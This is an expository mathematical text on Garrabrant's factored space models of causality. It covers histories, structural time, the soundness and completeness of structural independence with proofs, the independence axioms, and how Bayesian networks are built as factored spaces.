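In the mean example, X is the pair of coins (X₁, X₂), Y is their mean, N is a third coin that serves as noise, and Z = Y + N. The natural factored space has three indices with U₁ = X₁, U₂ = X₂ and U₃ = N, and its eight outcomes are the eight rows of the earlier table. The observation map sends each outcome to its values of X, Y and Z. The histories are:

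| Condition | X₁ | X₂ | X | Y | N | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | {1} | {2} | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| Y = 0 or Y = 1 | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | {3} | {3} |
| Y = ½ | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | ∅ | {3} | {3} |
| any one value of X | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | {3} | {3} |
| Z = 0 or Z = 2 | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| Z = ½ or Z = 1½ | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| Z = 1 | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | ∅ |

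In the row for Y = ½, the coins must be 01 or 10, and the noise can take any value. Each coin determines the other, so the history of each coin is {1, 2}. Z equals ½ + N, which depends only on the third index.

When Z = 1, either both coins are 0 and the noise is 1, or both coins are 1 and the noise is 0. These two outcomes differ in all three entries, so only ∅ and {1, 2, 3} disintegrate the event, and every variable that is not constant has the full history.

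Two variables are structurally independent given a third if their histories are disjoint for every value of the third. This condition holds exactly when they are independent given the third under all factorizing distributions. The table shows the three facts that the causal graph could not represent together. For each value of Y, the histories of X and Z are disjoint. For each value of X, the histories of Y and Z are disjoint because Y's history is empty. Without conditioning, the history of Z overlaps with that of the pair (X, Y), so Z depends on the pair. X and Y are also dependent given Z, because their histories coincide when Z = 1 and an overlap at one value of Z is enough to make them dependent.

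Histories also account for the independences that D-separation missed. When T is the pair (U₁, U₂) and S is its first entry, the histories H(S) = {1} and H(U₂) = {2} are disjoint. Given T, both S and U₁ are constant, so their histories are empty. In the example with a noisy reading W of the second coin, X₁ and Y together fix X₂, so given X₁ and Y, X₂ has an empty history and is independent of W. Finding these histories requires knowing which function of the coordinates each variable is, but doesn't require choosing parents for any of them.

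The drawback is that someone has to choose the coordinates. The table is based on the assumption that the two coins are independent. If they might influence each other, we can give the whole pair X one coordinate with four values, and then X₁, X₂, X and Y all have that coordinate as their history. All the results about X, Y and Z still hold, but the model no longer implies that X₁ and X₂ are independent.

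### Structural time

X comes before Y in structural time if H(X) ⊆ H(Y), and strictly before if H(Y) also contains other elements. In the weather model, cloud has the history {c}, rain has {c, r} and wet pavement has {c, r, w}, so the three come in the expected order. Constants come before everything. A background variable Uᵢ that can take more than one value comes before X exactly when i is in H(X). This partly justifies the name "history", since the history of X consists of the coordinates that come before it.

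The order can be stated without coordinates. X comes before Y if and only if every variable structurally independent of Y is also structurally independent of X.

If H(X) lies inside H(Y), any history disjoint from H(Y) is also disjoint from H(X), so the condition holds. Conversely, if H(X) does not lie inside H(Y), some index i is in H(X) but not in H(Y). The background variable Uᵢ has the history {i}, so it is structurally independent of Y but not of X, and the condition fails. In the mean example, the noise N is independent of Y but not of Z, which is why Z does not come before Y.

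Garrabrant, who proved this for factored sets in 2021, held that reading time as a closure property of independence is natural and applies beyond his own framework. The reading is attractive because independence, unlike the coordinates, can be detected in data. But the proof relies on being able to use any variable on Ω, including those that nobody can observe. Suppose we can observe only cloud and rain. A variable computed from them that doesn't depend on the entry at c has to be constant, because "rain in any case" forces it to be the same on cloudy and clear days with rain, "no rain" forces the same for days without rain, and "rain only if cloudy" links the two groups. So the only observable variables independent of cloud are constants, and rain passes the test for coming before cloud. In the full model, the response of rain to cloud rules this out, but that response is hidden.

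### Does this ordering deserve the name of time?

Garrabrant and colleagues interpret structural time as the order in which sources of randomness are settled. Suppose the background variables take their values one at a time, and say that X is fixed once every index in its history H(X) has its value. If H(X) ⊆ H(Y), X is fixed no later than Y whatever the order. If H(X) contains an index that H(Y) lacks, Y is fixed before X when that index comes last. So X comes before Y in structural time exactly when X is fixed no later than Y in every order.

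"Fixed" has to mean fixed regardless of which values come up. Suppose a variable is 1 when two coins both show 1, and 0 otherwise. A 0 on the first coin is enough to determine the variable, but the variable's history still contains both coins. Garrabrant made the same point on AXRP with the example of checking whether a string of bits is all zeros. A person checking the string can stop at the first 1, but his framework requires specifying in advance all the bits to be used.

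The mean Y and X both have the history {1, 2}, so each comes before the other and neither comes strictly first. This seems right as a statement about when values are fixed, because the mean of two numbers has its value as soon as they have theirs. A derived variable never has a larger history than the variable it is derived from, so Garrabrant's coarser descriptions are always "no later than" the finer ones. They are strictly earlier only if they ignore some coordinate entirely, as X₁ does.

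The same rule is harder to accept for ordinary causes and effects. Suppose a switch turns on a lamp without fail. The lamp's state is then a function of the switch's state, and both have the same history, so no factored space in which the switch always works can place the lamp strictly after the switch. A commenter on GreaterWrong gave the example of a computer that calculates a deterministic function, and noted that the output comes no later than the input in Garrabrant's sense, although the computer receives the input first. The commenter wrote that this "kind of seems like a feature not a bug", partly because it appeared to depend on leaving out the cases in which the computer fails to calculate the function.

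For example, if we add a coordinate for whether the lamp's bulb has burnt out, the lamp's history gains an index that the switch's history lacks, so the lamp comes strictly after the switch. If we then condition on the bulb working, the histories are equal again. The probability of a burnt-out bulb makes no difference and could even be zero, because histories depend only on which outcomes the space contains. The order of the two variables therefore depends heavily on whether we include burnt-out bulbs in the model, a choice that no amount of data from working bulbs could settle.

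If structural time is read as the order in which variables are settled, the lamp and the switch are settled at the same time, because no further randomness affects the lamp once the switch has its position. But this order doesn't capture the asymmetry that most people have in mind when they call the switch the cause, which is that flipping it changes the lamp while unscrewing the bulb doesn't move the switch.

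In a third case the order is reversed. Let A be the pair (U₁, U₂), and let B be its first entry, which somebody reads off later. Since H(B) = {1} and H(A) = {1, 2}, B comes strictly before A, although nobody could have read B off until A existed. On the authors' interpretation, the value of B was fixed when the first coin landed and the value of A only when the second did, so the later reading just reported a value that was already fixed. This answer is reasonable if B stands for the value, but less satisfactory if B stands for the event of reading it.

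Adding noise doesn't help here the way it did with the lamp. Suppose the reader sometimes makes a mistake, and let e be the index for the mistakes. The history of what the reader writes down is {1, e}, which is neither a subset nor a superset of {1, 2}. The note is an effect of A in the ordinary sense, but it comes neither before nor after A in structural time, because it doesn't depend on the second coin. In the factored space, that coin could have landed after the note was written. Structural time keeps only what holds in every possible order of settling, and the model doesn't include the order in which things actually happened.

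Garrabrant accepts some of these consequences on principle. He told AXRP that in his framework there is nothing real about variables beyond their information content. If X and X′ are exact copies, it makes no sense to ask whether Y responds to one or the other. He applied this to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor forecasts what you will choose and, depending on the forecast, either fills a box with money or leaves it nearly empty. If the forecast is always right, he would treat the forecast and the choice as a single variable at one point in "logical time", even though the forecast comes first in physical time. He said the situation seems circular only because logical time and physical time run in different directions.

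The GreaterWrong commenter also applied the definition to a physical field that evolves by a deterministic law which works equally well forwards and backwards. The coordinates are the field's states at each position at time 0. The finite theory does not strictly cover this case, but the pattern is clear. The value of the field at a given place depends on more of the initial state as we move away from time 0 in either direction. The field at time 2 therefore comes after the field at time 1, and the field at time −2 comes after the field at time −1, so both directions count as the future. More strangely, the field at time 1 comes before the field at time −2. The commenter thought the symmetry naturally matched that of the law but didn't know what to make of the comparison across time 0. If the coordinates are instead the states at time −5, the field at time −2 comes before the field at time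 1, as in ordinary time. The law is the same in both models, so the order of those two moments depends on the time at which the modeller places the independent randomness.

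## Structural independence and the theorem that ties it to probability

Two variables X and Y are structurally independent if their histories have no index in common:

H(X) ∩ H(Y) = ∅.

They are structurally independent given Z if, for every value z that Z can take,

H(X | Z = z) ∩ H(Y | Z = z) = ∅.

The definition mentions no probabilities. To apply it, we need only the factored space and the functions that define the variables.

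Without conditioning, X and Y are structurally independent exactly when we can split the indices into two groups such that X is a function of the entries in one group and Y is a function of the rest. When we condition on a variable Z, the split may differ from one value of Z to the next. Suppose a switch S has two positions. In one position, X is the first of two coin flips and Y is the second, and in the other they swap. In either position, one variable has the history {1} and the other has {2}, so X and Y are structurally independent given S. Without conditioning, both histories contain the switch and both coins, so X and Y are not structurally independent.

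A variable is structurally independent of itself only if it is constant, because only an empty history is disjoint from itself. Garrabrant proved the conditional version, that X is structurally independent of itself given Y exactly when X is a function of Y. So the structural independences in a factored space determine which variables are functions of which.

### The exclusive-or of two coins

The independence between the first of two fair coins and whether the coins match depends on the odds, and a short calculation gives the exact condition. Let U₁ and U₂ be independent coin tosses that show 0 with probability p and q, and let V be their exclusive-or, which is 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ. The history of U₁ is {1} and the history of V is {1, 2}, so the two are not structurally independent. To find out when they are independent in probability, we compare the chance that both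 are 0 with the product of their separate chances:

P(U₁ = 0, V = 0) = pq

P(U₁ = 0) · P(V = 0) = p · (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

p · (q − pq − (1 − p)(1 − q)) = p · ((1 − p)q − (1 − p)(1 − q)) = p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

Since both variables have only two values, the other three combinations give the same difference up to sign. U₁ and V are therefore independent exactly when p(1 − p)(2q − 1) is zero. This happens if the second coin is fair or if the first coin always lands the same way.

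Garrabrant and colleagues use this example to introduce structural independence, but they bias the wrong coin. They start with two fair coins, let the first show 0 on 51% of tosses, and conclude that the first coin and the exclusive-or are no longer independent. The two are still independent, because the difference is 0.51 × 0.49 × 0 = 0. If the second coin shows 0 on 51% of tosses instead, the difference is ½ × ½ × 0.02 = 0.005, so they are dependent. The mistake doesn't harm their point, because biasing the first coin makes U₂ and V dependent. By symmetry, the difference for that pair is q(1 − q)(2p − 1), which is no longer zero once the first coin is biased.

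Each factorizing distribution on the two coins is a point (p, q) in a square. U₁ and U₂ are independent at every point, but U₁ and V are independent only on the line q = ½ and the edges p = 0 and p = 1.

### The theorem

Mayer poses the general question as which independences follow from the independence of the background variables alone. Disjoint histories are clearly enough when we condition on nothing, since functions of separate independent sources are independent. It is less obvious that there is no other way for an independence to hold whatever the odds, or that conditioning doesn't create exceptions. The answer is the soundness and completeness theorem:

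Variables X and Y on a finite factored space are structurally independent given Z if and only if they are independent given Z under every factorizing distribution.

Soundness means that structural independence implies independence under every factorizing distribution, and completeness is the converse. By a classical theorem, d-separation is likewise sound and complete for the distributions that satisfy the Markov condition for a graph. X, Y and Z must be nodes or sets of nodes for d-separation, but they can be any functions on the factored space for structural independence. Mayer later extended the factored space theorem to continuous variables.

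It is enough to prove the theorem for events. The history of X given an event is the union of the histories of its individual values, so two variables have disjoint histories exactly when every value of one has a history disjoint from that of every value of the other. Independence of variables likewise means independence for every combination of values. So let A, B and C be events, where A might be "X = x", B "Y = y" and C "Z = z". We have to show that H(A | C) and H(B | C) are disjoint if and only if

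P(A ∩ C) · P(B ∩ C) = P(A ∩ B ∩ C) · P(C)

for every factorizing distribution P. If C has probability zero, both sides are zero and the equation holds trivially.

### Soundness

Suppose the histories are disjoint. Let J be the history of A given C, and let J′ contain all the other indices. J disintegrates C, so C = C_J × C_J′. Within C, the J-entries alone settle whether an outcome belongs to A, and they can occur with any of the other entries that C allows. Therefore

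A ∩ C = (A ∩ C)_J × C_J′.

The history of B lies inside J′, so the J′-entries settle whether an outcome in C belongs to B, and

B ∩ C = C_J × (B ∩ C)_J′.

An outcome is in both of these sets if its J-entries come from (A ∩ C)_J and its J′-entries come from (B ∩ C)_J′, so

A ∩ B ∩ C = (A ∩ C)_J × (B ∩ C)_J′.

Each of the four events in the independence equation is now the product of a set of J-entries and a set of J′-entries. Under a factorizing distribution, the probability of such a product is the product of the two sets' probabilities. Let a and c be the probabilities of (A ∩ C)_J and C_J, and let b and d be those of (B ∩ C)_J′ and C_J′. Then the left side is (ad)(cb), which equals the right side, (ab)(cd).

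The mean of two biased coins illustrates the proof. Let the first coin show 1 with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3, and let the noise be 1 with probability 0.2. C is the event that the mean is ½, A is the event that the coins show 01, and B is the event that the mean plus noise is 1½. Then a = 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, c = 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54, b = 0.2 and d = 1. Both sides equal 0.01296.

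### Completeness: no coordinate matters to both events

Completeness is harder to prove, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its proof the most technical contribution of their paper. We assume that A and B are independent given C under every factorizing distribution, and must show that no index is in both histories. The proof looks for the coordinates whose odds affect the probability of A given C.

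An index i is irrelevant to A given C if P(A | C) = Q(A | C) for all factorizing distributions P and Q that give C positive probability and have the same marginal distribution on every coordinate except possibly the i-th. Otherwise it is relevant. The cohistory of A given C is the set of all irrelevant indices.

For example, let C be the event that two coins match and A the event that the first shows 0. Then

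P(A | C) = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

This probability is ½ if both coins are fair, but 0.9 if the first is fair and the second shows 0 on 90% of tosses. So the second coin is relevant to the first given that they match, and the cohistory is empty. The history of the first coin given the match is {1, 2}, which is the set of relevant indices.

The proof shows that every index is irrelevant to A or to B given C, and that the history always consists of exactly the relevant indices. Together, these results imply that no index is in both histories.

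For the first part, take a pair P and Q that differ only in coordinate i, and let R = (P + Q)/2. R factorizes because it has the average of P's and Q's probabilities for coordinate i and their shared probabilities for the others. The average of two factorizing distributions usually doesn't factorize if they differ in more than one coordinate. For example, if one distribution always gives 00 and the other always gives 11, the two coins always match under their average, so they aren't independent. Since P, Q and R all factorize, A and B are independent given C under all three.

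We now write out the independence equation for R and multiply it by 4:

(P(A∩C) + Q(A∩C)) · (P(B∩C) + Q(B∩C)) = (P(A∩B∩C) + Q(A∩B∩C)) · (P(C) + Q(C)).

When we expand both sides, the terms that involve only P cancel, because A and B are independent under P, and the terms that involve only Q cancel for the same reason. Dividing the remaining mixed terms by P(C) · Q(C) and rearranging gives

(P(A | C) − Q(A | C)) · (P(B | C) − Q(B | C)) = 0.

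One of the two brackets must be zero, so a change from P to Q cannot affect the probabilities of both events.

The exclusive-or shows what goes wrong when a coordinate affects both. Suppose the second coin shows 0 on 51% of tosses, the first always shows 0 under P and always shows 1 under Q, and we condition on nothing. The first coin is constant under both P and Q, so it is independent of V under each. But going from P to Q lowers the chance that the first coin shows 0 from 1 to 0, and the chance that the coins match from 0.51 to 0.49. Under the average R, the first coin is fair and the dependence is ¼ × 1 × 0.02 = 0.005, as before.

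We have not yet ruled out that coordinate i affects A for some pairs of distributions and B for others. Suppose i is relevant to A, so that P(A | C) and Q(A | C) differ for some pair. They still differ if we change the pair slightly, because these probabilities vary continuously with the odds. Therefore, for every pair close to the original one, the change in coordinate i does not affect B.

To extend this to an arbitrary pair P* and Q*, we move from the original pair to the new one in a straight line. At stage λ, each coordinate's odds are a mixture of the old odds with weight 1 − λ and the new odds with weight λ. Call the resulting distributions P^λ and Q^λ, and consider

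f(λ) = P^λ(B∩C) · Q^λ(C) − Q^λ(B∩C) · P^λ(C).

The function f is a polynomial in λ, because the probability of an event is a sum of products of the coordinates' probabilities. It is zero for all small values of λ, where the pair is close to the original. A polynomial with infinitely many roots is zero everywhere, so f(1) = 0, which means that P*(B | C) = Q*(B | C). The index i is therefore irrelevant to B for every pair, which proves the first part.

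### Completeness: the history is the set of relevant coordinates

One direction of the second part has a short proof. Let J be the history of A given C. By the product formulas above, P(A | C) equals the probability of (A ∩ C)_J divided by that of C_J. Neither probability involves a coordinate outside J, so changing the distribution of such a coordinate does not change P(A | C). Every index outside the history is therefore irrelevant.

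For the other direction, let L be the cohistory and let K be the set of relevant indices. The history is the smallest set that generates A given C, so it lies inside K if K also generates A given C. This means showing that K disintegrates C and determines A within C.

We first show that changing the odds of all the irrelevant coordinates at once leaves P(A | C) the same. We start separately from the distributions before and after the change, and in each we replace the odds of the irrelevant coordinates, one by one, with even odds. Each replacement leaves P(A | C) the same and never removes a possible outcome, so C keeps a positive probability. Both sequences of replacements end at the same distribution, so P(A | C) was the same at both starting points. Changing the coordinates one by one directly from the first distribution to the second might not work, because a distribution along the way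 could give C probability zero, leaving P(A | C) undefined.

In particular, the probability of A given C does not change if we fix the irrelevant coordinates to any list of values α that can occur in C. Because the coordinates are independent, fixing these values has the same effect as conditioning on them. So A is independent of the irrelevant coordinates given C, under every factorizing distribution.

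Now let D be the event that the irrelevant coordinates have the values α. Under every factorizing distribution, A and D are independent given C, so the first part of the proof applies to them. Every index in K is relevant to A, so it is irrelevant to D. By the argument of the previous paragraph, with D in place of A, D is independent of the coordinates in K given C. Since α was arbitrary, the coordinates in L and those in K are independent given C.

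This holds in particular under a distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability, and it can hold there only if C = C_K × C_L. So K disintegrates C.

Finally, take two outcomes in C that have the same K-entries. For each outcome, the distribution that gives it probability 1 factorizes, since every coordinate is constant. These two distributions differ only in irrelevant coordinates, so they give A the same probability. That probability is 1 if the outcome is in A and 0 if it isn't, so either both outcomes are in A or neither is. K therefore determines A within C, which completes the proof.

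### The earlier proof with polynomials

Garrabrant used a more algebraic approach in 2021. He gave every value of every coordinate its own symbol. For two coins, the symbols could be a₀ and a₁ for the faces of the first and b₀ and b₁ for those of the second. Each outcome corresponds to the product of the symbols for its values, and the characteristic polynomial of an event is the sum of these products over its outcomes. The event that the coins match has the polynomial a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, and the whole space has (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁). Replacing each symbol with the probability of its value gives the probability of the event.

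If J disintegrates C, the polynomial of C is the product of one polynomial in the symbols for J and another in the symbols for the remaining indices. Garrabrant proved that, apart from constant factors, these are the only ways to factor it. Each term of the polynomial contains exactly one symbol from each coordinate, so two factors cannot both contain symbols from the same coordinate. The irreducible factors therefore correspond to blocks of indices, which are the minimal nonempty sets that disintegrate C. For three coins where the first two match, the polynomial is (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁)(c₀ + c₁), and the blocks are {1, 2} and {3}.

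Write [C] for the polynomial of C. If A and B are independent given C under every factorizing distribution, then

[A ∩ C] · [B ∩ C] = [A ∩ B ∩ C] · [C]

holds whenever the symbols for each coordinate are probabilities that add up to 1. Every term on either side contains exactly two symbols from each coordinate, so multiplying all of a coordinate's symbols by the same number scales both sides equally. The equation therefore holds for all positive values of the symbols, which makes it an identity between polynomials.

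Completeness then follows from unique factorization. Each irreducible factor of [C] divides the right side, so it must divide [A ∩ C] or [B ∩ C]. If it divides [A ∩ C], the corresponding block can take any combination of values in A ∩ C that it can take in C, independently of the other entries. Whether an outcome in C belongs to A then doesn't depend on that block, so the block is not in the history of A. The same argument applies to B, so no block is in both histories.

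For the first coin and the exclusive-or, the identity fails. The right side minus the left is

a₀a₁(b₀ + b₁)(b₀ − b₁),

which becomes p(1 − p)(2q − 1) when we substitute the probabilities.

The polynomial argument also gives a way to find an event's blocks, by factoring its polynomial. The 2024 proof requires less algebra, since it uses only the fact that a nonzero polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots. It also describes the history in terms of probability, as the set of coordinates whose odds can affect the event.

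### Independence on an open set

Completeness requires independence under every factorizing distribution, which nobody could check one by one. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken this requirement in their strong completeness result, which is that if X and Y are independent given Z for all distributions in some nonempty open set of factorizing distributions, then X and Y are structurally independent given Z. A set is open here if, for each distribution in it, the set also contains all factorizing distributions within some small distance.

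The proof uses the straight-line argument again. Let Q be a distribution in the open set and P any other factorizing distribution. As we mix the odds of Q with those of P, the difference between the two sides of the independence equation is a polynomial in λ, of degree at most twice the number of indices. This polynomial is zero while the mixture is close to Q, so it is zero at P as well. The independence therefore holds under every factorizing distribution, and structural independence follows by ordinary completeness.

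An open set in the square of distributions on two coins contains a small disc around each of its points, except for any part of the disc that falls outside the square. The line q = ½ contains no such disc, even though it contains infinitely many distributions. An experimenter who kept the second coin fair would find U₁ and V independent however many biases they tried for the first. They would have to change the odds of the second coin to see that this independence is a coincidence.

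By soundness, if X and Y are dependent given Z under even one factorizing distribution, they are not structurally independent given Z. Independence under a single distribution does not prove that they are structurally independent, because a single distribution is not an open set unless it is the only factorizing distribution on the space.

Coincidental independences are nevertheless rare. If X and Y are not structurally independent given Z, the factorizing distributions that make them independent given Z form a closed set that contains no nonempty open set. A finite factored space has only finitely many variables, counting variables as the same if they group the outcomes in the same way. Finitely many such closed sets can't cover all the factorizing distributions, so there is a factorizing distribution under which independence and structural independence agree for every choice of X, Y and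 Z.

If every outcome of the two coins has positive probability, two non-constant variables can be independent only if every combination of their values occurs. This takes at least four outcomes, and two coins have only four, so the only possible pairs are those formed from U₁, U₂ and V. Independence and structural independence therefore differ for some pair of variables exactly when at least one of the coins is fair or always lands the same way.

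Whether it is safe to ignore the exceptions depends on where the odds come from. If p and q were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that q = ½ would be zero. But people make coins to be fair. In the example with the switch, X and Y are independent without conditioning if the two coins have the same bias, and two coins from the same mint may well have it. The condition p = q holds only on a line in the square, but an ordinary manufacturing process could satisfy it every time. A factored space cannot represent the fact that two coordinates have equal odds, so the resulting independence counts as an accident in the model.

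A sample of real data also can't distinguish exact independence from very weak dependence. If the first coin is fair and the second shows 0 with probability 0.501, the correlation between U₁ and V is 0.002. A correlation of that size reaches twice its standard error only after about a million tosses. Strong completeness concerns exact probabilities, so inference from data still needs a faithfulness assumption.

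### Six rules of independence

Judea Pearl and others studied independence through a short list of axioms that a notion of independence may or may not satisfy. Garrabrant and colleagues use six of them to compare probabilistic independence, d-separation and structural independence. In the table, ⊥ means "is independent of" in the sense given by the column, and (Y, Z) is the pair of Y and Z.

| Rule | Statement | Probability | d-separation | Structural independence |
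|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If X ⊥ Y given W, then Y ⊥ X given W | yes | yes | yes |
| Decomposition | If X ⊥ (Y, Z) given W, then X ⊥ Y given W | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak union | If X ⊥ (Y, Z) given W, then X ⊥ Z given (Y, W) | yes | yes | yes |
| Contraction | If X ⊥ Y given W and X ⊥ Z given (Y, W), then X ⊥ (Y, Z) given W | yes | yes | yes |
| Intersection | If X ⊥ Y given (Z, W) and X ⊥ Z given (Y, W), then X ⊥ (Y, Z) given W | no | yes | no |
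| Composition | If X ⊥ Y given W and X ⊥ Z given W, then X ⊥ (Y, Z) given W | no | yes | yes |

A relation that obeys the first four rules is a semigraphoid. The theorem gives a quick proof that structural independence is a semigraphoid. If the premises of a rule hold structurally, they hold under every factorizing distribution. Probabilistic independence obeys the rule, so the conclusion also holds under every factorizing distribution, and by completeness it holds structurally.

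Garrabrant had proved these rules directly from histories, without using probability. Symmetry and decomposition are easy, but weak union is less so, because conditioning on more information can enlarge a history, as it does with the matching coins. Garrabrant showed that this happens only when the histories already overlap. If X and Y have disjoint histories given C, then learning the value of Y as well leaves the history of X unchanged. For contraction he also used a chain rule:

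H((X, Y) | C) = H(X | C) ∪ the union of H(Y | C, X = x) over all values x.

The history of a pair is therefore the history of one variable plus whatever the other depends on once we know the first. For the first of two coins and the mean of both, the coin's history is {1}. Once we know how that coin landed, the mean depends only on the second coin, so it adds {2}.

Structural independence must violate the intersection rule, because in the mean example both premises hold under every factorizing distribution, but the conclusion fails when the coins are fair. Composition is the only one of the six rules on which structural and probabilistic independence differ.

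Composition fails for probability, and the exclusive-or again provides an example. Let X be a one-bit message, let Y be a secret key chosen by tossing a fair coin, and let Z be the exclusive-or of the two, which the sender transmits. X is independent of Y. X is also independent of Z, because p(1 − p)(2q − 1) is zero for a fair key, however predictable the message is. An eavesdropper who sees only Z therefore learns nothing about X. But a recipient who has both Y and Z can recover X exactly, so X is not independent of the pair.

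In the factored space with one index for the message and another for the key, the histories are H(X) = {1}, H(Y) = {2} and H(Z) = {1, 2}. X and Z are not structurally independent, so one premise of the rule is false and the example does not violate it. The rule holds in general because the history of a pair is the union of the two histories, and if the history of X is disjoint from each of them, it is disjoint from their union. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the difference is that probabilistic independence concerns whether one variable provides information about another, while structural independence concerns whether the same source of randomness influences both.

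Composition is useful because it lets us test whether X is structurally independent of a group of variables by testing it against each member separately, which is not enough for independence in probability. Its drawback is that no factored space can have exactly the independences of the cipher, or of the uniform distribution on the four two-bit strings, as its structural independences, however many hidden coordinates we add. Causal graphs have the same limitation, since d-separation obeys composition too. Yet the designer of the cipher chose a fair key to make the message and the transmitted bit independent, so their independence is not an accident.

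## Bayesian networks and structural causal models as factored spaces

A Bayesian network is a causal graph with a probability table for each node. The table has one row for each combination of the parents' values, giving the probabilities of the node's values in that case. Garrabrant and colleagues turn the network into a factored space by giving each row of each table its own coordinate, which determines the value the node takes if its parents match that row.

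### One coordinate for each row

Let G be a directed acyclic graph in which each node has a finite number of possible values, at least two. The factored space has one index for each pair (v, x), where v is a node and x assigns a value to each of v's parents. The set at index (v, x) consists of the possible values of v. A node without parents has a single index.

In an outcome ω, a node without parents takes the value of ω's entry at the node's only index. Any other node v takes the entry at the index (v, x), where x is the combination of values that v's parents take in ω. This defines every node variable because the graph has no cycles. The observation map sends ω to the list of all the nodes' values.

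For the graph A → B, where A and B are each 0 or 1, there are three indices. The entry at a is the value of A, the entry at b₀ is the value B takes if A is 0, and the entry at b₁ is the value B takes if A is 1. Suppose that P(A = 1) = 0.3, that B is 1 with probability 0.2 when A is 0, and that B is 1 with probability 0.9 when A is 1. We give the three coordinates these probabilities and make them independent:

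| a | b₀ | b₁ | A | B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.056 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.014 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.126 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.216 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006 |
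| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054 |

The probabilities of the four rows in which B is 1 add up to 0.41, which is correct because 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41.

The earlier model of cloud, rain and wet pavement had three coordinates and 18 outcomes. The construction gives the same graph five coordinates and 32 outcomes, because rain and wet pavement each have a table with two rows. A node with k two-valued parents needs 2ᵏ coordinates.

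### From distributions on the graph to distributions on the space

A distribution P factorizes over G if the probability of every combination of node values x is the product of the entries in the tables:

P(x) = ∏ P(x_v | x_pa(v)), with v running over the nodes,

where x_pa(v) is the part of x that belongs to v's parents. This is equivalent to the Markov condition. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P factorizes over G if and only if the constructed space, with its observation map, is a factored space model of P.

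This is because the nodes take the values x exactly when, for each node v, the entry at the index (v, x_pa(v)) is x_v. These entries, one per node, are independent, so their probabilities multiply. For example, A and B are both 1 exactly when the entries at a and b₁ are both 1, whatever the entry at b₀ is, so the probability is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

The observation map sends eight outcomes to four observations, so it loses information about outcomes. The corresponding map between distributions can still be one-to-one. An arbitrary distribution on eight outcomes has seven free probabilities, but a factorizing one has three, one per coordinate. A distribution of A and B also has three. From the observed probabilities we can recover P(a = 1) as P(A = 1), P(b₀ = 1) as 0.14/0.7 = 0.2, and P(b₁ = 1) as 0.27/0.3 = 0.9.

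Garrabrant and colleagues state that the map is one-to-one for every graph and all factorizing distributions. This is slightly too strong, because their formula for the inverse uses the probability of a node's value given its parents' values, which is undefined if the parents never take those values. For example, if A is always 0, the entry at b₁ is never used, so changing its probabilities doesn't affect the distribution of A and B. The map is one-to-one if we require every combination of parents' values to have positive probability. Without this requirement, it still reaches every distribution that factorizes over G, because we can choose the undefined probabilities freely. The other results in this part of the paper need only this weaker property.

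### Separation and ancestry

Two sets of nodes are d-separated given a third set if and only if the corresponding variables are structurally independent given the variables of the third. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by linking the classical theorem about d-separation to their own soundness and completeness theorem. The classical theorem concerns all distributions that factorize over G, while theirs concerns all factorizing distributions on Ω. These two families produce the same distributions of the nodes.

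The paper also presents the classical theorem about d-separation as a consequence of the new one. The printed proof can't support that claim because its first step uses the classical theorem. A direct proof that d-separation matches structural independence would support it. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that such a proof is possible but do not give it.

A chain A → B → C of two-valued nodes illustrates this match. Its indices are a, b₀, b₁, c₀ and c₁. If B is 1, then either a is 0 and b₀ is 1, or a is 1 and b₁ is 1. This condition constrains a, b₀ and b₁ jointly, so the history of A given B = 1 is {a, b₀, b₁}. C then equals the value at c₁, so its history is {c₁}. These histories are disjoint, and the same is true for B = 0 with c₀ in place of c₁, so A and C are structurally independent given B. Without conditioning, both histories contain a, so A and C are not structurally independent.

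One node is an ancestor of another exactly when it comes strictly before the other in structural time. This follows because the history of a node variable consists of all the indices that belong to the node or its ancestors. Each of these indices matters in some outcome, since any row of a node's table can apply and the entries for different rows can differ.

Mayer observes that the two relations together determine the whole graph. D-separation determines which pairs of nodes have an arrow between them, and ancestry gives each arrow its direction. For example, A → B and B → A have the same d-separations, but H(A) is a strict subset of H(B) in the space built from A → B, and H(B) is a strict subset of H(A) in the space built from B → A. Data on A and B still can't distinguish the two graphs, because both spaces can model every distribution of the two variables.

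The construction also puts the lamp from the earlier example strictly after its switch. The lamp gets one coordinate for when the switch is on and another for when it is off, so the space contains outcomes in which the lamp fails, even if their probability is zero.

### What factored spaces can express and graphs can't

The construction can miss independences when one variable is a function of another. For example, the graph is X → Y → Z when X is two coins, Y is their mean and Z is a noisy copy of the mean. The construction gives Y a coordinate for each value of X, so Y is not the mean in many of the resulting outcomes. The space then implies only the independences that d-separation implies, and misses that Y and Z are independent given X. The earlier space for this example, in which Y has no coordinate of its own, does capture this independence.

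Garrabrant and colleagues use perfect maps to compare graphs with factored space models. A factored space model is a perfect map of a distribution, for a chosen family of variables, if its structural independences among those variables are exactly the independences in the distribution. If a graph is a perfect map of a distribution, the factored space built from it is too, because d-separation and structural independence agree there. However, some distributions have a factored space model as a perfect map but no graph that is one. The paper's example uses a space with only one factor.

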